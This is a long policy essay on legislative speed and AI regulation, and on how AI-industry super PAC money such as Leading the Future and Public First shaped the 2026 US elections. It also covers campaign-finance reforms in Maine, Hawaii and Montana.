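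Officials had often prepared a plan or draft bill in advance, too. US Treasury officials wrote a contingency plan for a bank rescue in April 2008, and British officials drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic years before COVID-19. The Atomic Energy Act, the slowest of the six, lacked both a settled text and agreement. Scientists attacked the first bill for giving the military too much control, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement in December 1945. The act is the closest historical parallel to a law on transformative AI, but the government already owned the whole atomic programme, whereas private companies own frontier AI.

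Only one of the six, the 26th Amendment, was a structural reform. The effort behind it had begun three decades earlier, according to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives. Counting from 1942, it took 29 years. Gigafact counts six other amendments that the states ratified in under a year, so quick ratification is less unusual than the record suggests. But ratification time is measured from when Congress proposes an amendment, after most of the political work is over. The fast cases show that a prepared reform can pass within months once the veto holders want it, but not how to win their support.

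### Did democracies respond more slowly to COVID-19?

The pandemic gave governments the same problem within a few weeks, so it is a better test than laws picked from different decades. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) found that stronger democracies adopted restrictions more slowly. They studied 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from mid-January to the end of March 2020, and modelled the daily rate at which they adopted national measures such as school closures and limits on movement.

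For each extra point on a 100-point index of electoral democracy, the rate of adoption was about 6% lower (estimated hazard ratio 0.939). Sebhatu and colleagues call this "slightly slower", but the standard deviation among their countries was 9 points. A difference of that size implies a rate 43% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 68%. The result was barely statistically significant (P = 0.048), and slower closing of schools and workplaces accounted for most of it. Imitation had a clearer effect. Each earlier adoption by a country in the same region raised the rate by 32%.

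Other researchers disagree about whether democracies were slower at all. *COVID-19 and democracy* (Sorsa and Kivikoski, 2023), a review of early research, describes the findings on timing as mixed. One study of 152 countries found no significant link between democracy and speed, another of 168 countries found no major link, and a study of 156 countries found that the most democratic ones responded fastest. A study of 125 countries found that democracies had weaker restrictions before their first case but closed the gap within a week after it. *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* (Redlin, 2022), however, used data from 173 countries up to October 2021 and found that democracies introduced lockdowns more slowly.

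Even if the slower estimates are right, the delays were short. In *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission*, less democratic countries acted earlier on average, but the mean delay after a country's first case was 13 days for school closures and 21 days for national lockdowns. These averages exclude countries that took more than 30 or 45 days. Democratic executives can evidently impose drastic rules within weeks when people are dying and neighbouring governments have already acted. Because these were emergency powers, the delays are weak evidence of how quickly the same countries could change a voting system.

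### What speed cost

Laws passed quickly gave legislators little time to find mistakes. The House passed the Patriot Act the day after its sponsor introduced the final text, and Russ Feingold was the only senator to vote against it. The government later relied on one section of the law to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section did not authorise this, and Congress voted that June to end the practice, almost 14 years after passing the law.

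Haste also gives power to whoever writes the first draft. Tsebelis calls the player who makes take-it-or-leave-it proposals the agenda setter. This player has more influence when the winset, the set of outcomes that the other players would accept over the status quo, is larger, because there are more outcomes to choose from. A crisis enlarges the winset, and the executive usually writes the draft. Congress approved the 2008 rescue as a plan to buy troubled mortgage assets. Within two weeks the Treasury announced that it would use much of the money to buy shares in banks. Many economists thought this plan was better, but legislators had not debated it.

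In Britain, prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act and found that all of them were wrong. The original US Atomic Energy Act cut Britain off from American nuclear research, despite the two countries' wartime partnership, and kept reactors under government ownership. Congress rewrote the act in 1954 to let private companies own reactors.

Not every fast reform ends this way. The 26th Amendment was adopted quickly and still stands, but its text is short and Americans had argued over the question since the Second World War. Nor does a slow process guarantee that a law will last. McCain–Feingold took more than six years to pass and lost a central provision in court less than eight years later. How long people have discussed an idea seems to matter more than how long the legislature takes over the final vote.

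### What AI could gain during a three-year process

METR's time horizon gives a rough way to express legislative delay in terms of AI progress. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) during a process that lasts *T* months. Over three years, it would grow 512-fold if it doubled every four months and roughly 35-fold if it doubled every seven. Starting from tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, AI would progress to tasks that take about ten working years at the faster rate, or eight or nine months at the slower rate. Over the 45 days that the Patriot Act took, the horizon would grow by only 30% even at the faster rate.

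This extrapolation is not a forecast, because it assumes that a trend measured over a few years continues unchanged. Shortages of computing power could slow the trend, and AI that automates AI research could speed it up. Over the six and a half years that McCain–Feingold took, the four-month rate would turn a week's task into one that takes a person about 16,000 years, which has no practical meaning. A horizon 500 times as long also would not make a system 500 times as useful or as dangerous.

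Even at the slower rate, a bill that identifies dangerous models by what they can do in the year it is drafted could be badly out of date when it takes effect three years later.

### Slowness as a safeguard

Some delay is deliberate. James Madison defended a second legislative chamber by arguing that "sinister combinations" become less likely the more the two chambers differ. Vetoes protect good laws as well as bad ones. Tsebelis declines to say whether faster change is better, because that depends on whether the status quo is worth keeping. A country with well-established civil rights, for example, benefits from rules that make those rights hard to remove.

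The political theorist William Scheuerman raises a similar concern about social acceleration, the faster pace of economic, technical and cultural change. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* draws on his work to argue that democracy is meant to slow decisions down so that the public can deliberate, parliaments can scrutinise and courts can review. When everything else speeds up, power moves to the few politicians who run the executive, and parliaments and courts come to look like obstacles. According to the ECPR, a European association of political scientists, politicians can either hurry and deliberate less, or slow down other parts of society and lose efficiency.

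The emergency laws fit acceleration theory, since the executive wrote the first draft of several of them, but the theory has weaker support as a general account. Van Kersbergen's *SLOMODEMO*, a research proposal on how social acceleration affects democratic problem-solving, repeats the criticism that the theory lacks causal and empirical precision. The COVID-19 studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether democracies were slower, which gives this criticism some support.

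The case for slowness is also harder to apply to AI. A veto protects the public when it keeps things as they are, as when a senator blocks a change to the tax code and the old code remains. If a senator blocks an AI bill, the law stays the same but companies keep training more capable models, so the situation the law governs keeps changing without a vote. Legislators can therefore deliberate for longer without harm only if AI development pauses in the meantime.

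Not all delay improves a decision. Irish legislators would have lost something by skipping the citizens' assembly and the committee, but it is much harder to say what New Zealanders gained when Labour broke its promise of a referendum. Cutting delays like New Zealand's sacrifices little deliberation, although the people who cause them have the most reason to keep them.

One way to deliberate and still act quickly is to hold the debate before the vote becomes urgent. New Zealand's parliament passed its Electoral Act in 1993 before the binding referendum, so a majority for mixed-member proportional representation (MMP) was enough to bring it into law. Legislators could similarly debate and draft an AI statute now for use after an incident. They would have to guess what kind of incident to prepare for, and they could guess wrong, as British officials did when they prepared for an influenza pandemic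 before COVID-19.

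## How AI money acts on politics

Political money can shape AI policy in the United States even if it changes few minds, because blocking a law takes less support than passing one. Opponents need to win over only one veto player. After the November 2026 elections, NDTV Profit quoted a spokesman for Leading the Future, an industry-funded group, as saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

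### Four channels

US law doesn't limit what a company may spend on lobbying but requires quarterly reports. For 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. In October 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the digital industry's entries in the EU's transparency register and found that it declared €151 million a year in lobbying spending, a third more than in 2023. Meta spent the most, at about €10 million. All these sums include lobbying on subjects other than AI, such as privacy and competition law. Full-year totals for 2026 are not yet available, because companies will not file their fourth-quarter US reports until January 2027 and the EU register covers only completed financial years.

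Lobbyists spend much of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain this by treating the lobbyist's research, draft text and vote counts as free labour that lets friendly legislators do more of what they already wanted to do. This help is probably more useful on AI than on most subjects, because few congressional offices employ anyone who could write a technical standard.

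Direct contributions to candidates are much smaller. Federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates, but a company can run a political action committee (PAC) that collects voluntary donations from its staff and shareholders and gives each candidate up to $5,000 per election. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have such committees and Nvidia does not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

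Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate the spending with candidates. Leading the Future is a network of them, funded mainly by the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national framework for AI instead of differing state laws. Its main committee passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that each of the two received $10 million in the second quarter of 2026. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded a rival network, Public First, which supports stricter rules and wants states to stay free to write their own. It also has separate committees for Democrats and Republicans.

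The advertisements seldom mention AI, so voters who see them usually don't learn what policy the funders want. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one that quoted President Trump's praise of Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican backed by Public First. Another commended Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat backed by Leading the Future, for standing up to drug companies. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, used the same approach in 2024. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary on advertisements that never mentioned cryptocurrency, according to Common Dreams' *How Crypto Giants Are 'Exploiting' Citizens United to Buy 2024 Elections* (2024).

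Nonprofits can also run issue advertisements, which promote a policy without asking anyone to vote for a candidate, and they do not have to name their donors. Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm called Build American AI. In June 2026 a watchdog, The Midas Project, linked Build American AI to social media accounts, one of which pretended to be an AI critic and posted memes promoting violence. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy. On the other side, Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash by April, and its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). At least $30 million had therefore come from undisclosed donors.

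### Dependence without bribery

In *Republic, Lost* (2011), Lessig argues that such money can corrupt a legislature without anyone taking a bribe. The framers of the US constitution, he says, meant Congress to depend on the people alone. Members now also depend on the small minority who fund campaigns, and they spend much of their time asking that minority for money. They learn what funders like and adjust their positions before anyone asks. Even if every donation is legal and every member honest, Lessig considers Congress corrupt as an institution because its dependence on funders pulls it away from the public.

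AI money harms the public only if funders and voters want different things, and on AI they often do. In a Pew survey cited by the Los Angeles Times, 58% of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Leading the Future's donors want lighter rules.

The election-law scholar Richard Hasen objects that "dependence corruption" is an argument for equality under another name, since people dislike it because the rich get more say. The theory is also hard to test, because a senator who drops an audit bill to avoid upsetting donors looks the same from outside as one who drops it because they think it is bad.

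The theory does draw attention to candidates whom neither AI network wants. In North Carolina, Nida Allam promised to take on the AI lobby, and The Nation (2026) reports that a Public First committee spent over $1.6 million in the final week of the primary to help her opponent, Representative Valerie Foushee. In Illinois, Leading the Future spent more than $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, who beat Junaid Ahmed, another critic of the industry. In 2026, candidates who favoured safety audits could find a large funder, and so could those who wanted Congress to override state laws. Candidates who wanted to stop frontier development altogether had far less money to draw on, even if many voters agreed with them.

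### Legislators whom nobody attacks

A super PAC can influence members of Congress it never spends money on. Tom Matzzie, who runs a super PAC backed by renewable energy companies, was unusually open about this after the 2026 elections. He says in Holzman's *Renewables Super PAC Takes a Victory Lap* that he loves it when members complain about his group, because he wants them to tell their colleagues what it does. When Representative Victoria Spartz lost her Indiana seat, the group emailed journalists: "We want her to know it was us."

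Suppose a member of Congress believes that sponsoring an AI bill carries a one-in-ten chance of provoking a multimillion-dollar opposition campaign, and that such a campaign would cut the member's chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then lowers that chance by two points on average. The loss is small, but if voters at home have never heard of the bill, the member gains no votes to offset it. Everyone in Congress can make the same calculation, so the super PAC can deter other members by paying for one campaign.

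The threat of attack spending weakens as more members defy it together. In late October the Leading the Future network had $34 million in cash, enough to target about four sponsors of a bill on the scale of its largest attack in 2026, but not 60 senators. Such threats should work best when a bill is new and needs its first few sponsors. They can also backfire if voters dislike the industry, because the targeted member can campaign on the industry's opposition.

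Chamon and Kaplan (2013) formalize this logic in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*. In their model, an interest group threatens to fund a candidate's opponent unless the candidate supports its position. If the candidate gives in, the group doesn't have to make that payment, so recorded contributions show only part of its influence. The model predicts that groups with a narrow interest will give mostly to candidates who are sure to win, and Chamon and Kaplan found this pattern in US House elections from 1984 to 1990.

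There is less direct evidence that threats change policy. In *Crypto companies poured over $119 million toward influencing federal elections* (Fadel, 2024), Rick Claypool, research director of the consumer group Public Citizen, said that Fairshake, the crypto industry's fund, had led lawmakers to soften their positions. Claypool is a critic of the industry and gave no count of changed votes. Fairshake also spent heavily in 2024 to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic. Brown lost, but he won a Senate seat again in 2026.

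### The Bores race

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member running in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. He was far behind the leading candidates at the time, and the attack gave him a "nice boost", according to Weigel (2025) in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

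In its first television advertisement against Bores, the network argued that his bill would lead to job losses in New York and claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX, were backing him. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found the funding claim inaccurate. Bores had taken donations from people in the effective altruism movement, which Bankman-Fried had supported before his arrest.

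By the primary on 23 June 2026, Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against Bores. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him, while HR NEWS (2026), using totals from federal filings, puts the figure at $13.2 million. A separate super PAC may account for the difference. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that a committee launched by the crypto investor Chris Larsen spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores.

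Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, by 35% to 39.1% with 85% of the vote counted. A super PAC supported by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher. Together with the $8 million spent against Bores, that brought outside spending against Bores or for Lasher to about $18 million, compared with $15 million on Bores's side. Lasher also had the endorsements of the governor and the retiring incumbent. With a margin of about four points, either Leading the Future's advertisements or those endorsements could have decided the race, but there is no way to tell whether either did.

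The result changed policy less than the spending might suggest. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act without attracting a similar attack, according to WYSU (2026). Leading the Future's campaign makes more sense as a warning to other legislators who might write similar laws than as an attempt to elect an opponent of the act. Bores believed that the industry wanted to make an example of him.

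The warning also caused trouble for the people who sent it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees protested after the race and that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October and said through a spokesman that he would not give again.

### The 2026 totals

The figures for the whole election come from different kinds of source.

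| Spender | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | NDTV Profit, which does not attribute it |
| Public First | Over $63 million | The group's own count |
| Fairshake (crypto) | $166 million | NDTV Profit, which does not attribute it |
| Elon Musk | Over $445 million | Public Citizen's analysis of federal filings |

Common Dreams' *Before Citizens United, Corporations Spent $12.8 Million on 2010 Elections* (2026) cites the figure for Musk's spending, which went to conservative candidates and causes. The two AI networks together spent about a quarter as much.

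Federal filings give lower totals for both networks than the table does. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted only direct spending on races up to 26 October. By that count, Leading the Future had spent $34.8 million ($27.4 million on primaries and $7.4 million on the general election), and Public First had spent about $24.4 million. Spending in the last week, state races, issue advertising and running costs could help explain the gap. Announced sums are even less reliable. Leading the Future first advertised $140 million in commitments, but by June 2026 it had raised only a little over half of that.

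### The general election

Both networks spent heavily in the primaries and then largely withdrew. According to Sledge's analysis, reported by HR NEWS, only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Sledge says they withdrew because they discovered that voters disliked data centres and AI itself. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future says that money does more in primaries, where it can make candidates known and shape their views on AI policy. Both explanations could be true, but Leading the Future ended October with almost as much cash as it had spent on races all year, which suggests that it would have done more if its help had been welcome.

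The largest exception was the $4.8 million that two closely linked committees, American Mission and Building the Future, spent on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, Republicans who had each received more than $500,000 from American Mission, lost House races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Musk spent roughly $224 million in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

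These defeats are weak evidence about AI money in particular, because they came during a national swing to the Democrats in which Republicans who received no money from the industry also lost. Leading the Future also began supporting Graham in the final weeks of her campaign, when her seat was already in danger. Money often goes to candidates because they are struggling, which makes it look less effective than it is.

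The winning candidates that AI money supported did not always share the funders' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails on AI.

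### Why win rates say little

By NDTV Profit's count, voters elected 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future, with two races still undecided, and 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. The count is not clear evidence of a victory for the industry's side, because many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and had little record on AI, according to NDTV Profit. One example is Julia Letlow, whom Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) described as the frontrunner for a Senate seat in solidly Republican Louisiana. Incumbents who run again almost always win, as OPB's *4 charts show where money is going in the midterms* (2026) points out.

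Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning without its help and 8 who each have a 50% chance. It should expect 42 of the 48 to win even if its money has no effect. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing each candidate's chance of winning with and without it, then adding up the differences. Public First's lower win rate could equally mean that it chose harder races or that it spent badly.

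Spending on safe seats can still make sense. A group that wants legislators' goodwill, rather than a change in who is elected, should back candidates who are certain to win. Chamon and Kaplan's model predicts this pattern, which would give Leading the Future influence over members whose elections it did not affect.

### What research finds that money buys

The best-known study of unequal influence is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). It covers 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 on which pollsters had surveyed Americans. It compares three predictors of whether the government adopted each change within four years: the views of people with median incomes, the views of people at the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of major interest groups. With all three in the model, the estimated effect was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups,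 and a statistically insignificant 0.03 for people with median incomes.

Critics have shown that this result is easy to overinterpret. Middle-income and affluent people usually want the same policies, so middle-income people often get what they want. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) used the same data and found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. On those, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. Gilens and Page also did not measure donations, so the affluent could be getting their way because they vote more or resemble the people in office.

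Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested experimentally whether donations increase access to politicians. A political organisation emailed 191 congressional offices, asking them to meet local supporters who had given money to campaigns. The emails were randomly assigned to describe these people either as donors or only as constituents. The member of Congress or the chief of staff was made available by 12.5% of offices told that the supporters were donors, compared with 2.4% of those told only that they were constituents. Because of the random assignment, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. However, the experiment measured only access to meetings, which may not change what politicians do.

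Money seems to have little effect on how people vote in general elections. In a later paper, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact such as canvassing, phone calls and mail, and estimated its average effect on voters' choices in general elections at zero. Most people already know which party they support. In a primary, the candidates all belong to the same party and voters may not have heard of any of them, so advertising can influence them more. The parties' own super PACs also rarely spend large sums in primaries, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). This supports Leading the Future's stated reason for concentrating on primaries.

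*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) notes that candidates, parties and groups spent about $3 billion in the 2000 election to influence a government with a budget of nearly $2 trillion. It argues that if donations bought policy that cheaply, companies would have given far more. Of the earlier studies of votes in Congress that it reviews, only about one in four supported the idea that contributions buy votes. The paper concludes that most donors are individuals who give because they enjoy taking part in politics.

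Their paper came out before the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision opened the way for super PACs, and the sums have grown since. Companies gave super PACs $737 million for the 2026 elections, about four times the total for the 2022 midterms, according to Public Citizen figures reported in *$737 Million* (HR NEWS, 2026). That is still small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that AI companies are investing in infrastructure. The $54 million that Leading the Future spent is about 0.05% of $100 billion. Either AI companies could profitably spend much more on politics, or they have found that extra money buys little.

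Studies of votes also miss much of what lobbies want, such as a sponsor dropping a bill before it reaches a vote or a committee removing a clause in private. When a threat to spend money succeeds, there is no payment to count. Roll-call evidence is a reason to doubt that donors buy individual votes, but it does not show that industries have no influence.

How closely voters follow an issue probably matters as much as the money. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared fights over corporate takeover rules in several countries. Managers usually won when the public ignored the issue, but their advantage shrank once people paid attention. Public attention to AI grew during 2026. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will fear voters on this issue much more than they fear pro-AI spending.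 He works for a progressive group that wants this to be true, but the retreat from the general election fits his view. Few voters will follow the technical details of an AI law, so the industry should have more influence over those details than over whether Congress acts.

### Donors who want stricter rules

Anthropic and the other funders of Public First say they want safer AI, but their money influences politics through the same channels. Legislators who come to depend on it depend on funders rather than voters, as Lessig describes. His test applies even when donors have good aims or aims that most voters share this year.

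Anthropic may sincerely want regulation, but it also has a commercial stake in which rules pass. It sells AI, and as a large developer it can bear compliance costs more easily than a small rival. In 2024 it objected to parts of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, including what it called "pre-harm enforcement", according to Sludge's *AI super PACs are unleashing millions to tilt primaries in their favor* (2026). After the legislature amended it, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Public First later gave $3 million to a committee supporting the bill's author, Scott Wiener, who won a seat in Congress.

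Public First spent over $1.6 million in the primary to help Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, keep her seat. If Leading the Future had spent this money, safety advocates would have accused it of buying access to the people who write AI policy. Kalla and Broockman's experiment gives no reason to think that access works differently when the donor worries about catastrophic risk.

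Anthropic made its gift on the condition that Public First Action not spend it on elections. But the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for policy work, which leaves more of its other donors' money for campaigns. Reports conflict on how much Anthropic gave. Most cite the $20 million from February 2026, but Scripps News reports that the company supplied half of the $80 million Public First Action had raised, which would be $40 million. A second gift would explain the difference, but outsiders cannot easily check because the nonprofit does not have to publish its donors.

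Defenders of these donors can argue that staying out would leave Leading the Future unopposed, and that legislators who expect support from one side have less reason to fear attacks from the other. This is a reasonable argument for funding legislators whom the industry has threatened, as Public First did with Bores. It is weaker when the money helps an incumbent against a challenger who wanted to be tougher on AI companies, and it does not justify keeping donors' names secret.

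## Attempts to limit money in politics

Leading the Future, Public First and Elon Musk could legally spend as much as they did in 2026 because the US Supreme Court treats most limits on election spending as limits on free speech. Voters in Maine, Montana and Michigan and legislators in Hawaii have still recently passed laws to reduce the influence of such money. How much those laws could reduce the influence of AI money depends on four court rulings.

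### What the courts allow

In the 1970s Congress limited what people could give to candidates and what they could spend independently to support them. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on contributions because a candidate might do a favour in return for a large gift. It struck down the limits on independent spending, reasoning that almost every way of reaching the public costs money, so a cap on spending reduces how much people can say. The Court also upheld disclosure rules and voluntary public funding of campaigns.

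*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) gave companies and unions the same right as individuals to spend independently of candidates, though they still may not contribute to federal candidates. Soon afterwards, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington created the super PAC by striking down limits on donations to groups that only spend independently. The court reasoned that because such spending cannot corrupt a candidate, donations that fund it cannot either. Other courts followed the decision, and the Supreme Court has never reviewed it, according to the Bangor Daily News (2025).

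On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) that parties may spend unlimited amounts in coordination with their candidates. The limits for 2026 had been as high as $130,600 for a House candidate and about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state. Super PACs still may not coordinate with candidates, and the limits on donations to candidates and parties remain. In a dissent quoted by Ballotpedia, Justice Elena Kagan warned that a donor who can give a candidate only $7,000 will now be able to pay the candidate's bills by giving a party as much as half a million dollars.

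This extra route matters little to AI donors who give super PACs tens of millions of dollars, but the Court's reasoning matters more to anyone who wants to stop them. The majority held that governments may limit campaign money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption (the exchange of money for an official favour) or its appearance. Lessig's "dependence corruption" involves no such exchange, so it cannot justify a limit under this ruling. Reformers can try to change the constitution, argue that a particular limit prevents corrupt exchanges, or look for ways to reduce private influence without limiting speech.

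### A constitutional amendment

A constitutional amendment could overrule all four decisions. One version would have let Congress and the states set "reasonable limits" on raising and spending money to influence elections. In September 2014 it got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 needed to end debate and 13 short of two-thirds of the chamber. More than 20 states have passed resolutions calling for an amendment of this kind, but 38 would have to ratify one.

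The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the 2014 text because it feared that legislators would use the new power to censor their critics. Supporters replied that courts could still strike down unreasonable limits and that the text protected freedom of the press. The objection is serious because incumbents would set the limits on their challengers' spending.

An amendment would not have stopped any of the AI spending in 2026 unless Congress had also passed a statute setting the limits. But only an amendment combined with such a statute could have capped all the spending, including Musk's $445 million.

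### Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs

In November 2024, about 75% of Maine's voters approved a $5,000 limit on contributions to super PACs. The measure rests on Lessig's legal theory. If a senator offers to block a bill in return for a donor giving $1 million to a super PAC that supports her, the gift is part of a corrupt deal, even if the super PAC spends the money independently by choosing its advertisements without consulting her. Equal Citizens (2025), an organisation Lessig founded, argues that the Supreme Court has consistently accepted limits on contributions as a way to prevent such deals. On this view, the *SpeechNow* decision wrongly treated a gift to a super PAC as if it were spending.

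The theory fits the Court's quid pro quo test better than Lessig's broader argument about dependence does, but the first court to consider the theory rejected it. On 15 July 2025 a federal court in Maine blocked the cap, holding that *Citizens United* rules it out, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* (2025). A federal appeals court in Boston heard arguments on 29 July 2026, according to Miller's *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs* (2026), but had published no ruling by early December.

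A win for Maine would put the Boston court in conflict with other appeals courts, which could force the Supreme Court to take up the question. If Maine loses, the justices will probably decline to hear the case, the Maine Policy Institute expects. According to The Nation, this has split reformers over whether to concentrate on state and local reforms or rely on one national test case.

Maine's cap covers only state elections, so it would not have affected the 2026 congressional races. A federal cap of the same size would have changed those races a great deal, because Leading the Future would have needed 10,800 donors giving $5,000 each to raise $54 million.

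Its main funders could still have bought advertisements themselves, because *Buckley* protects an individual's own spending. This is the main practical objection to a cap. But Andreessen and Brockman would have had to advertise separately and name themselves as the sponsors, instead of pooling their money in committees called Think Big and American Mission. Where voters distrust the industry, this would probably have made the advertisements less effective.

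### Redefining corporate powers

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, has proposed using corporate law to get around *Citizens United*. States create corporations and decide what powers they have. A state could therefore decline to give them the power to spend on elections, which would leave them unable to use the right to spend that *Citizens United* recognized. KTVU's *New Hawaiian law limits corporate spending on politics* explains that the state's law covers companies registered elsewhere as well as local ones.

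Hawaii's governor signed the first such law on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The state's attorney general had opposed it, and her office told legislators that the bill was "likely impossible to defend", according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Last-minute proposal threatens Hawaiʻi bill to limit corporate spending in elections* (2026). The state House briefly tried to replace it with a cap like Maine's, but the federal appeals court that covers Hawaii has already rejected such caps. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued in September. *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026) covers that case and one other federal suit.

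Montana's version, Initiative 194, passed on 3 November 2026 with 65% of the vote and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*, "artificial persons", including companies, nonprofits and trade associations, lose the power to spend anything of value to support or oppose a candidate, party, political committee or ballot measure. An organisation that does so anyway forfeits the privileges Montana law gives it, such as limited liability, which protects owners from a company's debts. To regain them, it must give up an amount equal to everything it spent and promise to comply in future. Individuals, political committees and most news publishing are exempt.

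The measure applies to any "election held in this state" and makes no exception for federal races, although supporters often describe it as a limit on spending in state politics. The law firm Skadden, in *Michigan And Montana Voters Approve Ballot Measures Further Restricting Corporate Political Spending* (2026), reads the text as broad enough to cover federal races and reports that the drafters intended this. Applying it to congressional races would raise a further legal problem, because the Federal Election Campaign Act preempts state rules on federal elections. Montana could argue that it is regulating corporations, not elections, but no court has yet accepted that argument.

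If the initiative had been in force in 2026 and had covered federal races, American Mission could still have spent its half a million dollars on Aaron Flint's House race in Montana, because it is a political committee. Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman could still have funded it as individuals. A company such as Anthropic could not have paid for election spending in the state, even through a nonprofit, because under the initiative's text an outside organisation that finances such spending counts as doing business in Montana. The law might therefore have restricted Public First, which has a large nonprofit arm, more than Leading the Future. Justin Levitt, a professor of election law, says in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *What to know about Hawaiʻi's efforts to limit corporate donations in politics* (2026) that wealthy individuals such as Musk spend far more than companies do.

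#### The free-speech challenge

Bradley Smith, a Republican former member of the Federal Election Commission, calls the corporate-powers theory a "semantic" trick to get around a Supreme Court ruling. He also expects courts to reject any law that makes ordinary government services depend on how the recipient behaves. The objection has force, because if a state could remove a constitutional right by declining to grant the matching power, it could presumably also create companies without the power to criticise the governor.

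Montana has lost a similar case before. It banned corporate election spending in 1912, after copper-mining magnates had dominated its politics for decades, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2012 under *Citizens United*, according to Thomas in *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*. Reformers hope the new legal basis will lead to a different outcome. In Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United*, Greenwood, a defender of the theory, predicts that even this Court would hesitate to say that the First Amendment controls corporate law.

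Other objections concern which groups the law would restrict. Thomas (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Challenges Montana Anti-Dark Money Initiative Days After Voters Approve It* that the Frontier Institute, a conservative think tank in Montana, fears the law could affect its legislative scorecards and its analysis of new laws. The institute's president told Hansen, in *Lawsuit challenges newly passed initiative to limit corporations' political spending*, that a nonprofit could lose its legal status over a Facebook post about a property tax. Montana's Chamber of Commerce adds that a family farm or restaurant could not publicly answer a ballot measure aimed at it. Jeff Mangan, who founded the campaign for the initiative, replies that businesses may still inform the public about local issues but may not use company funds to campaign. The line between the two will often be unclear, because an analysis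 that concludes a tax measure would bankrupt local shops both informs voters and gives them a reason to vote no.

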